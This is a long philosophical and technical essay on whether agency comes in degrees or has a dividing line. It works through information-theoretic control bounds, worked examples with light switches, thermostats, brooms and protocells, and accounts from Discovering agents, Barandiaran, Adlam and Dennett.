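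Touchette and Lloyd's original proof treats the controlled system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy stays constant. Their later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a second proof, which treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop controllers, one for each possible reading. After a reading, the average uncertainty about the system is H(X|C). The controller's action can then remove at most ΔH_open, so someone who knows the reading still has, on average, at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open bits of uncertainty about the final state. This lower bound also holds for someone who doesn't know the reading. The controller can therefore reduce the initial uncertainty, H(X), by at most ΔH_open + H(X) − H(X|C), where H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

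The open-loop term must be defined carefully, because an action may remove more entropy after a sensor reading than before it. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, so its position has an entropy of 2 bits. Lever A moves a ball from box 2 to box 1 and otherwise does nothing. Lever B moves a ball from box 3 or 4 to box 1, from box 1 to box 3, and from box 2 to box 4. Pulling either lever blindly removes half a bit. Now suppose a sensor reports whether the ball is in the first two boxes or the last two, which is 1 bit of information. A controller that pulls A in the first case and B in the second always gets the ball into box 1. It therefore removes all 2 bits, which is more than the half bit removed by a blind pull plus the 1 bit from the sensor.

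In the later paper, Touchette and Lloyd deal with such cases by defining the open-loop term as the largest reduction from any starting distribution. If the ball is in box 1 or box 2 with equal probability, lever A removes one bit. The limit is then 1 + 1 = 2 bits, which the controller reaches.

Other researchers have extended the bound to repeated actions and to quantities other than entropy. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports a similar result for the physical entropy of systems that a controller acts on repeatedly. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* credits Delvenne and Sandberg with a version for a broader class of cost functions, which measure how bad each outcome is.

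### An almost nonexistent agent

Touchette and Lloyd's main example is a controller that can either flip a bit or leave it alone, like the button that reverses the light at every press. When the light is equally likely to be on or off, pressing the button without checking the light leaves its entropy at 1 bit, so the open-loop term is zero.

Suppose a machine presses the button whenever its sensor reads "on", and the sensor is wrong with probability *e*. When the reading is right, the light ends up off, and when it is wrong, the light ends up on. The light is therefore on at the end with probability *e*. If *h*(*e*) is the entropy of something that happens with probability *e*, the machine has removed

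1 − h(e) bits

The mutual information between the sensor and the light is also 1 − *h*(*e*) bits, so the machine removes as much entropy as the bound allows.

| Sensor error *e* | Chance that the light ends up off | Entropy removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.49 | 51% | 0.0003 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 0.11 | 89% | 0.50 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 |

At *e* = 0.5 the sensor's readings are random, and the machine has no control over the light. At *e* = 0.4 the machine fits the definition of an agent as a controller coupled to a representation. Its sensor carries information about the light, the reading determines whether the machine presses the button, and the button changes the light. But the machine removes only 0.03 bits, so if the definition is right, it is an agent only to a very small degree.

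The curve has no jump or corner between 0.5 and 0, and it is nearly flat close to 0.5, where halving the sensor's advantage over chance cuts the entropy removed to about a quarter of its previous value. Control of the light therefore fades gradually. This supports the continuity argument for one simple system but not for all systems, because an unstable system can require a minimum amount of information before any control is possible.

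Like Conant and Ashby's standard for regulators, this measure doesn't depend on which outcome the controller was supposed to bring about. If the sensor is always wrong (*e* = 1), the machine leaves the light on every time, which also removes a full bit of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd count both cases as optimal. The measure can also stay the same when the controller has a large effect. If the light starts out on nine times in ten and the sensor errs one time in ten, the machine leaves it off nine times in ten. This nearly reverses the light's behaviour, but the entropy is 0.47 bits both before and after. A measure of agency would also have to include the target.

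### Weak actions and coarse sensors

An agent can also be weak because it hardly acts on what it detects. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a *proportional controller*, which corrects a fixed proportion of the error it measures, called the *gain*. Suppose a room's temperature typically differs from the target by 2 °C and the sensor is typically wrong by 1 °C (both are standard deviations of normal distributions). The sensor then supplies about 1.16 bits of information per reading. With a gain of 1, the controller corrects the whole measured error, including the sensor's error, and removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the temperature. The best gain is 0.8, which removes all 1.16 bits. A gain of 0.1 removes 0.15 bits, and a gain of 0.01 removes only 0.014.

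At a gain of 0.01, the heating controller removes less entropy than the light machine with *e* = 0.4. Its sensor is good, but it uses almost none of the information. Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as its improvement over open-loop control divided by the information it gathers. The light machine has an efficiency of 100% and the heating controller about 1%. Both are very weak agents measured by the entropy they remove, but only the heating controller would improve much with a stronger action.

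Some features of controllers come in whole numbers, which seems to be a problem for the continuity argument. Suppose a temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in a range 8 °C wide, and a sensor sorts it into equal bands. With eight bands, a controller that moves the middle of each band to the target removes 3 bits of entropy from the temperature. It removes 2 bits with four bands, 1 with two and none with one. Because a sensor can't have a number of bands between one and two, going from two bands to one eliminates the last bit of reduction in a single step.

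However, an engineer can make the two-band sensor unreliable before removing it, so that it errs one time in a hundred, then one in ten, and finally half the time, when its bands no longer matter. The same approach might work for the hierarchies that Babcock and McShea use to grade agency. The number of levels in a hierarchy is always whole, but the top level's influence on the one below could weaken gradually until the top level made no difference.

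### Agency as predictability

Bits of entropy measure a controller's effect on one chosen system. A more general proposal came from a discussion of how to detect dangerous AI systems. In *Detecting agents and subagents* (2015), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that one could find a powerful agent without knowing its internal structure. He defined the agent as the part of the world that it would be most valuable to know about or change at a given moment. He accepted that the definition might pick out other things, such as an asteroid on course for the Earth, provided that they were also very important.

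A reader replied that this was really a definition of powerful things, and offered an explicitly continuous definition of agency. In this definition, a subsystem's agency is the degree to which good models of it predict its behaviour in terms of high-level effects on the world around it. A model is good if it is unusually accurate for its complexity. "Spherical", for instance, is a good description of the Earth's shape because no other description of that length is nearly as accurate.

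Under this definition, a strong chess program has a high degree of agency because a good model of it refers to its effect on the game. A complete description of its code would be very long, and few people could use it to predict the next move. The prediction that the program will checkmate a beginner is short and almost always right.

The reader concluded that very simple systems cannot score highly. If a short description fully covers a system's behavior, attributing a purpose to the system does little to improve predictions. The thermostat's whole rule is to switch on below 19.5 °C and off above 20.5 °C. "It keeps the room at about 20 °C" is hardly shorter and omits some of what the thermostat does. The definition places the thermostat near the bottom of the scale but does not exclude it.

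On this definition, agency also depends on circumstances. A chess program has much agency when it is connected to a game and little otherwise, and part of an AI system may lose most of its agency when someone cuts it off from its tools. The reader's main worry was therefore that the definition measures power as well as agency. By this measure, giving a person an army increases their agency, although their abilities and aims stay the same. The reader was unsure whether this was a flaw, and suggested defining power separately, as the degree to which a subsystem has large effects on the systems that contain it.

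Bloom and Leventov claim in an Alignment Forum entry on agency that the more agentic a being is, the better one can predict its actions from its goals. They also distinguish two reasons for a lack of agency. A rock has no goals and cannot act, while a child may have goals but no freedom to pursue them. But predictability from goals is not enough for agency, since one can perfectly predict a ball's path into a bowl by supposing that it wants to reach the bottom. The continuous definition handles the ball better, because the laws of motion predict its path just as briefly without referring to a goal.

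The definition is hard to apply to borderline cases. The reader admitted that it replaces one vague notion with several others, such as "good model" and "high-level effect", and did not give a formula. It can also give a different result from the measure in bits, because it is based on how much a system's purpose adds to an explanation of what the system does, while the measure in bits is based on how well the system controls something. For example, the light machine with a perfect sensor removes all the uncertainty there is to remove, but its agency is low under the definition because it is a very simple system.

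### Several graded properties

Other accounts divide agency into several properties, each of which comes in degrees. *Agency from a causal perspective* includes freedom and influence among these properties. Freedom depends on the options open to the agent. A thermostat can choose only the heater's output, while most people can choose from a wide range of physical actions and things to say. Influence depends on the consequences of the agent's actions. The same language model has much more influence when millions of people use it than when only its developers do. Both properties can shrink towards zero, but freedom in this sense doesn't depend on how well the agent chooses among its options.

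In *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022), the neuroscientists Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell propose eight criteria for a system that causes things in its own right:

- thermodynamic autonomy, which means that it keeps itself out of equilibrium with its surroundings
- persistence over time
- endogenous activity, which starts inside the system and is not just a reaction
- holistic integration of the parts
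- low-level indeterminacy, which means that the physical details do not completely fix what happens next
- multiple realisability, which means that different physical arrangements can have the same role in the whole
- historicity, the influence of the system's past on how it now works
- agent-level normativity, which means that things can go well or badly for the system itself

Potter and Mitchell treat every criterion as a dimension along which systems vary. A candle flame keeps itself out of equilibrium for an hour or two, but little in its past affects how it burns. A thermostat persists for decades, but a cold room is not bad for the thermostat. A bacterium meets most of the criteria more fully than either. Critics could accept these comparisons and still ask whether every criterion comes in degrees. Low-level indeterminacy is the most doubtful, since the physical details either fix the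 outcome or don't. If they don't, though, the range of outcomes they leave open could still be wider or narrower.

Levin arranges systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. One has to alter a mechanical clock's parts, but need only change a thermostat's target. One can train a dog with rewards, and can often give a person a reason. He treats these examples as points on a continuum, with many systems in between. A commenter on *Discovering agents* also cites the classes of agent in Russell and Norvig's textbook as evidence that agency is a gradient, but those classes rank capability, not agency.

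People who doubt that agency has a precise definition can also accept that it comes in degrees. The essay *We are confused about agency* compares agency with life, which takes many forms and uses many mechanisms but still follows some common principles and limits. In the discussion below the essay, one participant listed about twenty systems and asked which were agents. Another described agents as a cluster of things that share properties such as learning and planning, and doubted that a natural sharp definition existed. This participant called the thermostat "a very weak agent, or not an agent", accepted without qualification that a rocket that continuously estimates its own position and steers by the estimate is an agent, and said that evolution by natural selection is not one.

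In the verdict on the thermostat, "very weak agent" and "not an agent" are nearly interchangeable. The two differ little if agency is a continuous scale, but if it has a dividing line, the verdict leaves open the most important question, which is what side of the line the thermostat falls on. The list also included Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that uses information about single molecules to reduce the entropy of a gas, and the answer for it was "sort of". Touchette and Lloyd compare feedback controllers to this demon.

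### Is everything an agent?

If agency can be arbitrarily weak, almost everything may have some. Barzegar and colleagues allow that an electron might be an agent. Critics of graded theories point to rocks and black holes, and argue that a word that applies to everything doesn't distinguish one thing from another.

Even a rock is hard to exclude. A 1 kg rock in a room with 60 kg of air releases heat when the air cools and absorbs heat when the air warms. Ignoring the walls and furniture, a loss of heat that would have cooled the air by 1 °C cools it by 0.987 °C when the rock is there. The rock's temperature carries information about the room, determines how much heat the rock gives off, and so reduces the effect of disturbances. If heat losses vary at random, the rock lowers the entropy of the room's temperature by about 0.02 bits, not far below the 0.03 bits that the light machine removes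 at *e* = 0.4.

One contributor to an online discussion of agency tests proposed definitions on black holes, and observes that black holes tend to count as agents under definitions based on optimisation or compression. Whatever shape matter has before it falls in, an outside observer afterwards sees only a black hole with a certain mass, charge and spin. Many starting points lead to the same kind of result, as they would with a system that pursued a goal.

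Under Touchette and Lloyd's distinction, a black hole's effect belongs in the open-loop term because the black hole, like the reset machine, sends many states to one without using any information about the starting state. A scale that counted only the improvement due to information would therefore give it a score of zero for swallowing matter. But the scale would not exclude the rock, because the heat the rock gives off depends on its temperature, which follows the temperature of the room.

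People who think agency comes in degrees usually reply that a value near zero can be ignored. Glass conducts electricity, but so poorly that engineers use it as an insulator, and conductivity is still a useful concept. On this view, a rock is a very slightly effective temperature controller, but that is unimportant for nearly every purpose. The word "agent" can apply to systems with enough agency to matter, as "conductor" applies to materials that conduct well enough.

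The reply works for the small rock but less well for large ones. A stone church might contain 12 tonnes of air within 1,000 tonnes of masonry. If the temperature changes slowly enough for all the stone to respond, a heat loss that would cool the air alone by 1 °C cools it by about 0.015 °C. This lowers the entropy of the temperature by around 6 bits, far more than the perfect light machine can remove. Few people think that a church is more of an agent than that machine, or that thickening its walls makes it more of one. The church's score is well above zero, so a defender needs another reason to discount it.

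One possible reason is that the stone cannot respond differently. The light machine could press or not press in either situation, and an engineer could rewire it to respond to the same reading in the opposite way. Nobody can alter the stone to make it give off heat when the air is warmer than it is. A measure that counted only responses that could have been different would exclude the church. But it would then have an entry condition in addition to measuring the strength of control, and a purely continuous view was supposed to do without one.

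### Near zero on which scale?

Ignoring small values also requires a way to tell which values are small. An engineer can do this easily for conductivity, knowing how much current a circuit can tolerate. Agency has no such reference point, and even the light machine's 0.03 bits may be small or large depending on how one counts.

The machine's score is for one decision based on one reading. Suppose it instead takes 101 readings, each with an independent 0.4 probability of being wrong, and acts on the majority. The majority is wrong only about 2% of the time, so the machine removes about 0.85 bits, even though its sensor is no better. An observer would consider the machine almost no agent at all if they scored each reading separately, but a fairly good controller of the light if they scored the whole procedure.

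The choice of formula also matters. At *e* = 0.4 the light ends up off 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 100% for a perfect machine. The machine is therefore 20% of the way from chance to perfection, although it removes only 3% of the entropy. Both scores are zero when the sensor is useless, rise steadily as it improves and reach their maximum when it is perfect, but a score of 20% is much harder to ignore than one of 3%.

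The two scores are zero for the same machines of this kind, and they rank any two of them in the same order. Neither score determines how little control is negligible, because that depends on what someone wants the machine for. A light that is off 60% of the time is of little use in a bedroom, but a gambler who could get the same odds on a coin toss would soon make a lot of money.

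## The case for a dividing line

If agency can shrink towards nothing, someone has to decide how little of it is negligible. The alternative is that agency has conditions, and a system that fails any of them has no agency. Many legal concepts work this way. In English law, a person making a will has to put it in writing and sign it in front of two witnesses. A signed page without witnesses is invalid rather than partly valid, however clear the person's wishes are.

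Suitable conditions for agency would exclude the stone church, no matter how well its walls keep the temperature steady. Anyone defending a dividing line would also need to answer the continuity argument, according to which agency fades as gradually as the parts it depends on.

### Self-maintenance and internal control

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives three conditions for agency. *Individuality* means the system itself marks off what belongs to it from its surroundings. *Interactional asymmetry* means the system is a source of activity and is not only acted on by its surroundings. *Normativity* means the system regulates this activity by norms, so that some outcomes are better for it than others.

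A bacterium looking for sugar meets all three conditions. Its own chemistry builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water. It uses energy from food to turn its flagellum, a whip-like tail. It swims in straight runs with random tumbles between them, and makes the runs longer when the sugar gets more concentrated. On average, this takes it towards food and keeps it alive. Barandiaran and colleagues think that even protocells, much simpler chemical systems enclosed by a membrane, can be genuine agents. On their account, an agent doesn't have to be alive, but its activity has to help sustain it.

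A thermostat fails at least two of the conditions. A factory made its casing, the household chose its target temperature, and the thermostat will last just as long if the room stays cold. The church fails for similar reasons, since its walls don't repair themselves or regulate anything to preserve themselves.

Babcock and McShea also look for agency inside the system, but they don't tie it to survival. They call a system goal-directed if it returns to its path after a disturbance and can find that path from different starting points. By this definition, a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it towards the bottom. The rock controls no part of itself, whereas a bacterium controls its flagellum. For the same reason, a swimmer dragged out to sea by a current is goal-directed in their sense but is not acting as an agent. A swimmer who heads the same way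 to escape noisy children is acting as an agent, because the swimmer's own wish for quiet directs the muscles.

The two accounts disagree about some cases. Babcock and McShea count a hurricane as an agent to some degree, because its rotating winds direct the formation of its own eye. They also hold that a bacterium has more agency where there is no sugar to follow, since nothing outside it then influences its direction, though they accept that it eventually starves. If agency consists in regulating one's activity in order to keep going, the bacterium seems to have more agency when it follows sugar, because that is its best example of such regulation.

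### A test by intervention

*Discovering agents* defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The definition does not refer to self-maintenance. It comes with an experimental test, which the paper illustrates with a mouse.

The mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so one time in four it slides to the side opposite the one it chose. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left.

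An experimenter changes one fact about this world and repeats the game until the mouse has had time to learn it. If the cheese is now on the right only one time in ten, the two probabilities swap, and the mouse should start choosing left. It should also choose left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times in four.

Two more experiments show why the mouse adapted. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If the experimenter instead carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, it no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the cheese either. This confirms that it adapted earlier because of what its choices led to.

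A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The church also fails, because its walls would release heat just as before even if that heat somehow began to cool the air.

A thermostat doesn't adapt when the effect of its actions changes. If an electrician replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and makes the room colder. However, designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. *Discovering agents* therefore counts the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. It treats most programs trained by reward the same way, because the training process adapts to changes in what the program's actions achieve, while the finished program usually doesn't.

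In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Discovering agents*, a commenter objected that most people think of agents as physical systems and would find it odd to include the process that created them. The commenter also doubted that policies form a separate, slowly changing layer, since people can change a policy after a single event. Suppose, for example, that a more advanced thermostat detects that the room cools whenever its switch closes, and reverses its rule. One engineer might say that it has adapted its policy, and another that it has always had one long policy that covers both heaters and coolers.

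The test gives a yes-or-no answer because any change in policy counts, however small. A system can therefore qualify as an agent even if it hardly adapts. A mouse that used to choose at random and now chooses the better side 51% of the time has adapted, but distinguishing it reliably from a mouse that still chooses at random would take about 20,000 trials. *Discovering agents* notes that an exact measurement would require infinitely many games.

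The proof that the test correctly identifies agents avoids such cases by assuming that agents always make the best available choice. A mouse that did so would switch sides abruptly when the chance of cheese on the right dropped below one half, but real mice are less consistent.

### Comparing possible actions

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) give a stricter account in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. They require an agent to build a model of its world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

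In one example, someone has to choose between walking to campus and taking the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8. Exercise is worth +5 to this person and getting wet −10, so walking is worth −5 in the rain and +5 if it stays dry. The expected utility of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. If the bus has a higher expected utility, the person should take it.

To compare the two options, the person has to apply the same information about the morning to both, which Adlam and colleagues describe as copying the model once for each option. A thermostat makes no such copies, because it has a fixed response to each reading. Adlam and colleagues regard it as an agent only in a broad, metaphorical sense, although they don't claim that theirs is the only legitimate concept of agency.

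Defenders of a dividing line accept that it is blurred for ordinary physical systems. A system that applies a simple formula to past cases does not model the consequences of its actions, but a system that does model them also relies on similarities to past cases, so the two differ in degree.

Some researchers argue that the boundary between agents and other systems is sharp in purely quantum systems, where nothing in the surroundings favours one set of states over another. A device can copy a quantum bit that is definitely 0 or definitely 1. If it receives a superposition, which combines the two, it produces a linked pair of bits instead of two independent copies. More generally, no quantum operation can perfectly copy every unknown state (the *no-cloning theorem*). A quantum system can do one calculation exactly with an unknown state, but it therefore cannot try two actions on the same state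 and compare the results. Even with unlimited copies, no quantum operation can select and carry out the better action for every possible state.

If the copies can be imperfect, the distinction becomes a matter of degree again. *Fidelity* measures how close a copy is to the original, and a perfect copy has a fidelity of 1. When a device makes *M* equally good copies of one unknown quantum bit, the best possible fidelity is (2*M* + 1)/(3*M*). This is 0.83 for two copies and 0.70 for ten, approaching 0.67 as the number grows. A random guess has an average fidelity of 0.5.

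Adlam and colleagues also tested several quantum circuits that try out actions and then attempt to bring about a target state. The average fidelity was around two thirds, which they consider too low for agency. One circuit tried out only a single action and fell back on another without testing it. They call it a "proto-agent" because it doesn't compare options, even though, with perfect copies, it did just as well as a circuit that tested both actions.

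This sharp line does not help much with thermostats, bacteria or people, because they all have access to information they can copy. But it does show that a system can fail to meet a condition because of a law of physics, not just because it is too weak.

### A minimum with degrees above it

Some accounts combine a dividing line with a scale. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls the dividing line the "agenthood minimum". It has five elements:

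- perception, which provides information about the situation
- intent, which is what the system is committed to
- affective-conative inference, which weighs what matters at the moment and why
- constraint, which limits what the system may do
- feedback, which revises the other elements in the light of what happens

A system that lacks any one of the elements is not an agent, whatever else it can do. Above the minimum, agency increases as the elements become more fully present, until it is complete.

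The account is purely theoretical and mainly concerns AI assistants that decide for themselves when to act. For example, an assistant might receive a warning from its user's workplace, several messages about a school event and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. It has to judge which of these justifies interrupting the user. A thermostat never faces such a choice, so it probably does not meet the minimum for agency.

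Dias Ferreira rejects the view that agency is the sum of a system's components. Suppose each of five elements is scored from 0 to 1, and a system scores 1 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. Its average is 0.8, which suggests a strong agent. Multiplying the scores instead gives 0, as the minimum requires. But if the fifth score is 0.001, the product is also 0.001. A minimum that each element can meet "at least in part" therefore still allows a system with almost no agency to count as an agent.

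Eslami and Yu rank AI systems on five levels. A level 1 system has a fixed control law, a level 2 system adapts its parameters and builds up memory, a level 3 system chooses between tools and strategies, a level 4 system rearranges its own components, and a level 5 system revises its goals. But they call a system with a fixed control law "nonagentic", even if it runs without any human help. Level 1 therefore makes most sense as the zero of the scale, with the dividing line between levels 1 and 2.

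That line is easy to state, because a system either determines some part of its control scheme or none of it. But a controller that changes its parameters by a billionth a year behaves almost exactly like one that never changes them. A fixed rule may also govern how the parameters change, as in the thermostat that reverses its response, so it can be unclear whether the control law has changed at all.

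Babcock and McShea are also ambiguous about the bottom of their scale. They say that the falling rock is not an agent, but elsewhere they say it has "little agency" and is "negligibly agential". If a system without any internal hierarchy has no agency, there is a line between the rock and the bacterium. If the rock has very little agency, their account is another version of the view that agency has no dividing line.

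Barzegar and colleagues call their line between systems with and without parts an "agency threshold", above which complexity comes in degrees. The parts must also interact in a way that organises information. They add that whether an atom has parts depends on whether one describes it as a single thing or as several particles.

A threshold could also apply to a system's influence, but a threshold on a continuous quantity is convincing only if something important changes there. If a heater had to be able to change a room's temperature by at least 1 °C to count as part of an agent, one that could change it by only 0.99 °C would be excluded, although the two are hardly different kinds of thing.

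### A sharp line on a continuous scale

In some controlled systems, something important does change. Suppose a person is balancing a broom upright on one hand. If the hand stays still, the broom's lean *x* grows by a fifth at every step, where a step might be a tenth of a second. The person makes a correction *u* at each step, so

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

If the correction is proportional to the lean, *u* = −*kx*, where *k* is the gain. Substituting this into the equation gives

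x(t+1) = (1.2 − k) x(t)

Each step multiplies the lean by 1.2 − *k*. The lean shrinks toward zero only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so *k* must be between 0.2 and 2.2. Below 0.2, the corrections are too weak and the lean keeps growing. Between 1.2 and 2.2, the hand overshoots and the broom swings from side to side, but each swing is smaller than the last. Above 2.2, the swings grow.

| Gain *k* | Factor per step | Lean after 100 steps, starting from 1° | Typical lean in a draught |
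|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.01 | 2.7° | grows without limit |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1° | grows without limit |
| 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.37° | 7.1 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.00003° | 2.3 |
| 1.20 | 0 | 0° | 1 |

The last column covers the case where random draughts push the broom a little at every step. It gives the typical lean as a multiple of the typical push.

As the gain increases smoothly, what eventually happens to the broom changes abruptly at 0.2. This refutes the claim that small changes in a controller's strength can never add up to a sharp difference. Whether two atoms form a molecule depends on a similar threshold.

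Controllers just either side of the line differ completely only in the long run. After ten steps, or one second, a lean of 1° has become 1.10° with a gain of 0.19 and 0.90° with a gain of 0.21. In a draught, a controller just above the line is almost useless. With a gain of 0.201, the typical lean is 22 times the typical push, so the person may well drop the broom.

### The least information that control requires

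A similar line exists for information. Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, proved versions of the *data-rate theorem* in the early 2000s. If a system's deviation from its target grows by a factor *a* at every step, no controller can stabilise the system without receiving more than log₂ *a* bits per step on average. For the broom, the threshold is log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits per step.

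To see why, suppose the person knows only that the lean is within a 2° range. After one step, the range has grown to 2.4°. Moving the hand shifts the whole range but cannot narrow it. Only new information can do that, and the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the broom is leaning left or right, can guarantee no more than a halving of the range.

If the person gets an answer every three steps, the range grows by a factor of 1.2³ = 1.73 and then halves, which leaves it at 86% of its previous width. After ten answers, it has shrunk to 23% of its original width. If the person gets an answer every four steps, the range grows by a factor of 2.07 before halving, which leaves it at 104% of its previous width, and after ten answers it has grown to 144% of its original width. The first rate, 0.33 bits per step, is above the limit. The second, 0.25 bits per step, is below it, so nobody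 can keep the broom up indefinitely at that rate, however they use the answers.

Touchette and Lloyd's bound gives the same figure. Each step adds 0.26 bits to the entropy of the lean, and a correction that ignores the lean removes none of that entropy, so a controller needs at least 0.26 bits of information per step to stop the entropy from growing.

Unlike the broom, a light stays as it is until someone presses the button, so even 0.03 bits of information make the light machine slightly better than chance. A person who received 0.03 bits per step about the broom would still drop it, only slightly later than someone with no information.

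### One system, one task

People who think agency comes in degrees can accept all this and reply that the line has little to do with agency in general, because it depends on the controlled system. A shorter broom falls faster. If its lean grows by half at every step, the gain must be between 0.5 and 2.5, and the controller needs more than 0.58 bits per step. A person who always responds with a gain of 0.3 can balance the long broom but not the short one. If the gain decided whether someone was an agent, this person would stop being an agent when they picked up the short broom.

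Many systems have no such line. A room that is warmer than its surroundings cools by itself. If its deviation from the outside temperature shrinks by a tenth at every step, it settles even if the controller has zero gain and no information. A thermostat still has to act to hold such a room at 20 °C, but the temperature stays bounded as its control gradually weakens.

Success also depends on the task. Someone who has to keep the broom up for only two seconds may succeed with a gain of 0.19 if the broom starts nearly upright.

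Another problem is that the line separates successful control from failure rather than agents from other systems. Elastic cords tied to the broom could pull it back with a force proportional to its lean. If stiff enough, they would fall on the same side of the line as the hand, even though they have no sensor and make no choices.

The reply is weaker against accounts based on self-maintenance. An engineer decides which broom a controller has to balance and for how long, but a cell has to maintain itself whether or not anyone assigns it the task. Suppose a protocell loses some of its membrane every hour and rebuilds some. If it ends each hour with 101% of the membrane it started with, it will have 2.7 times as much after 100 hours. If it ends each hour with 99%, it will have 37% after 100 hours and be on the way to falling apart. The same equation describes the broom, but the protocell's outcome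 determines whether the system continues to exist.

Even this line depends on the surroundings. The same protocell might grow in a warm solution full of nutrients and break down in cold water. That is not necessarily an objection, since people also die where they can't breathe. But a crystal can also grow in one solution and dissolve in another, so Barandiaran and colleagues need their other conditions to distinguish protocells from crystals, and these conditions may not have a sharp threshold.

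### Vague borders

The continuity argument is a sorites argument. Even if its defenders are right that no sharp line separates agents from other systems, the two may still differ in kind. Noon is in the day and midnight is in the night, even though nobody can name the second at which day turns into night.

Philosophers disagree about how vague words apply to borderline cases. Some, most prominently Timothy Williamson, hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Others think that its meaning leaves some cases undecided. On both views, even if a thermostat is a borderline agent, that is no reason to think that clear agents differ in how much agency they have.

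A third group holds that a statement such as "this is a heap" can be partly true. This view introduces degrees of truth, which are different from amounts of a property. "He is tall" is completely true of a man 2 metres tall and of one 2.1 metres tall, although the second is taller. "It is an agent" could likewise be only partly true of a thermostat and completely true of a mouse and a person. Its degree of truth alone would not show whether the person is more of an agent than the mouse.

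A property can have a vague border without coming in degrees. Pregnancy is an example. An egg cell takes hours to fuse with a sperm, and the embryo attaches to the womb about a week later. For several days it may be unclear whether the woman is pregnant, and doctors could reasonably draw the line in different places. Likewise, Levin's observation that an egg develops gradually into an adult shows at most that there is no exact moment at which an agent appears.

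Defenders of a scale of agency need comparisons between systems that are clearly agents. Babcock and McShea compare a dung beetle with a human being. The beetle can walk in a straight line away from a dung pile, steer around obstacles and look for a mate, but it lacks the internal structures needed to thread a needle or write an essay. They conclude that the human has more control over itself and therefore more agency. Someone who thinks agency has no degrees could accept that the human has more control and say that this merely makes the human a more capable agent.

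Defenders of a dividing line have to specify the difference in kind, and their proposals conflict. Barandiaran and colleagues count the bacterium as an agent. It probably isn't one by itself under the test in *Discovering agents*, because it would presumably go on tumbling in the same way if tumbling suddenly had the opposite effect. Like the thermostat, it might qualify only together with the process that created it, in this case evolution. It also fails the conditions of Adlam and colleagues unless it can model and compare possible actions. A chess program that compares thousands of moves comes much closer to meeting them, but it does nothing to keep itself in existence.

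## The case that agency depends on how a system is described

The bacterium is an agent on one account but doesn't meet the conditions of another. One of the accounts may be wrong, or the two may describe the same bacterium differently, and the question of whether it is an agent may have no answer until someone chooses a description.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's physical composition and the laws of physics. This should always work in principle but is often too laborious. The *design stance* assumes that the thing will work as designed. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, though the prediction may fail if someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

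Someone who takes the *intentional stance* towards a system treats it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want, given its situation and purpose. They then predict that it will do what best serves those wants in light of those beliefs.

Suppose a chess player has 40 legal moves. If all are equally likely, the uncertainty about the next move is 5.3 bits. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen moves in a typical position are worth considering. If six moves remain and are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2.6 bits. The intentional stance has roughly halved the uncertainty without any information about the player's brain or circuits.

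Dennett uses the term *intentional system* for anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity, and he holds that having beliefs is nothing more than being such a system. The strategy works to some extent for clams, thermostats and even apple trees, some varieties of which can be described as "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. Dennett doesn't try to separate systems that really have beliefs from those that only behave as if they did.

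If agency depends on how a system is described, everything could be an agent. We could describe a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to remain there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replies that this prediction adds nothing, because we already knew the lectern would stay where it was and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

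Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Martians who could predict people by physics alone would have no use for the intentional stance, so people might be believers only to observers with human limitations. Dennett answers that the Martians could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares and still miss a real pattern. They would miss it if they did not see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Seeing the pattern makes it possible to predict what happens with other brokers and other orders.

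He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both overhear a woman on the telephone repeat that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, then ask the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating the course of every vehicle on the way, and can't understand how the human made it with so little information.

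Anyone can adopt the intentional stance towards anything, but Dennett holds that how well it predicts behaviour is an objective fact. He accepts that the patterns it relies on have gaps. When people deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, and two different interpretations of one person may predict that person's behaviour equally well.

### Real patterns

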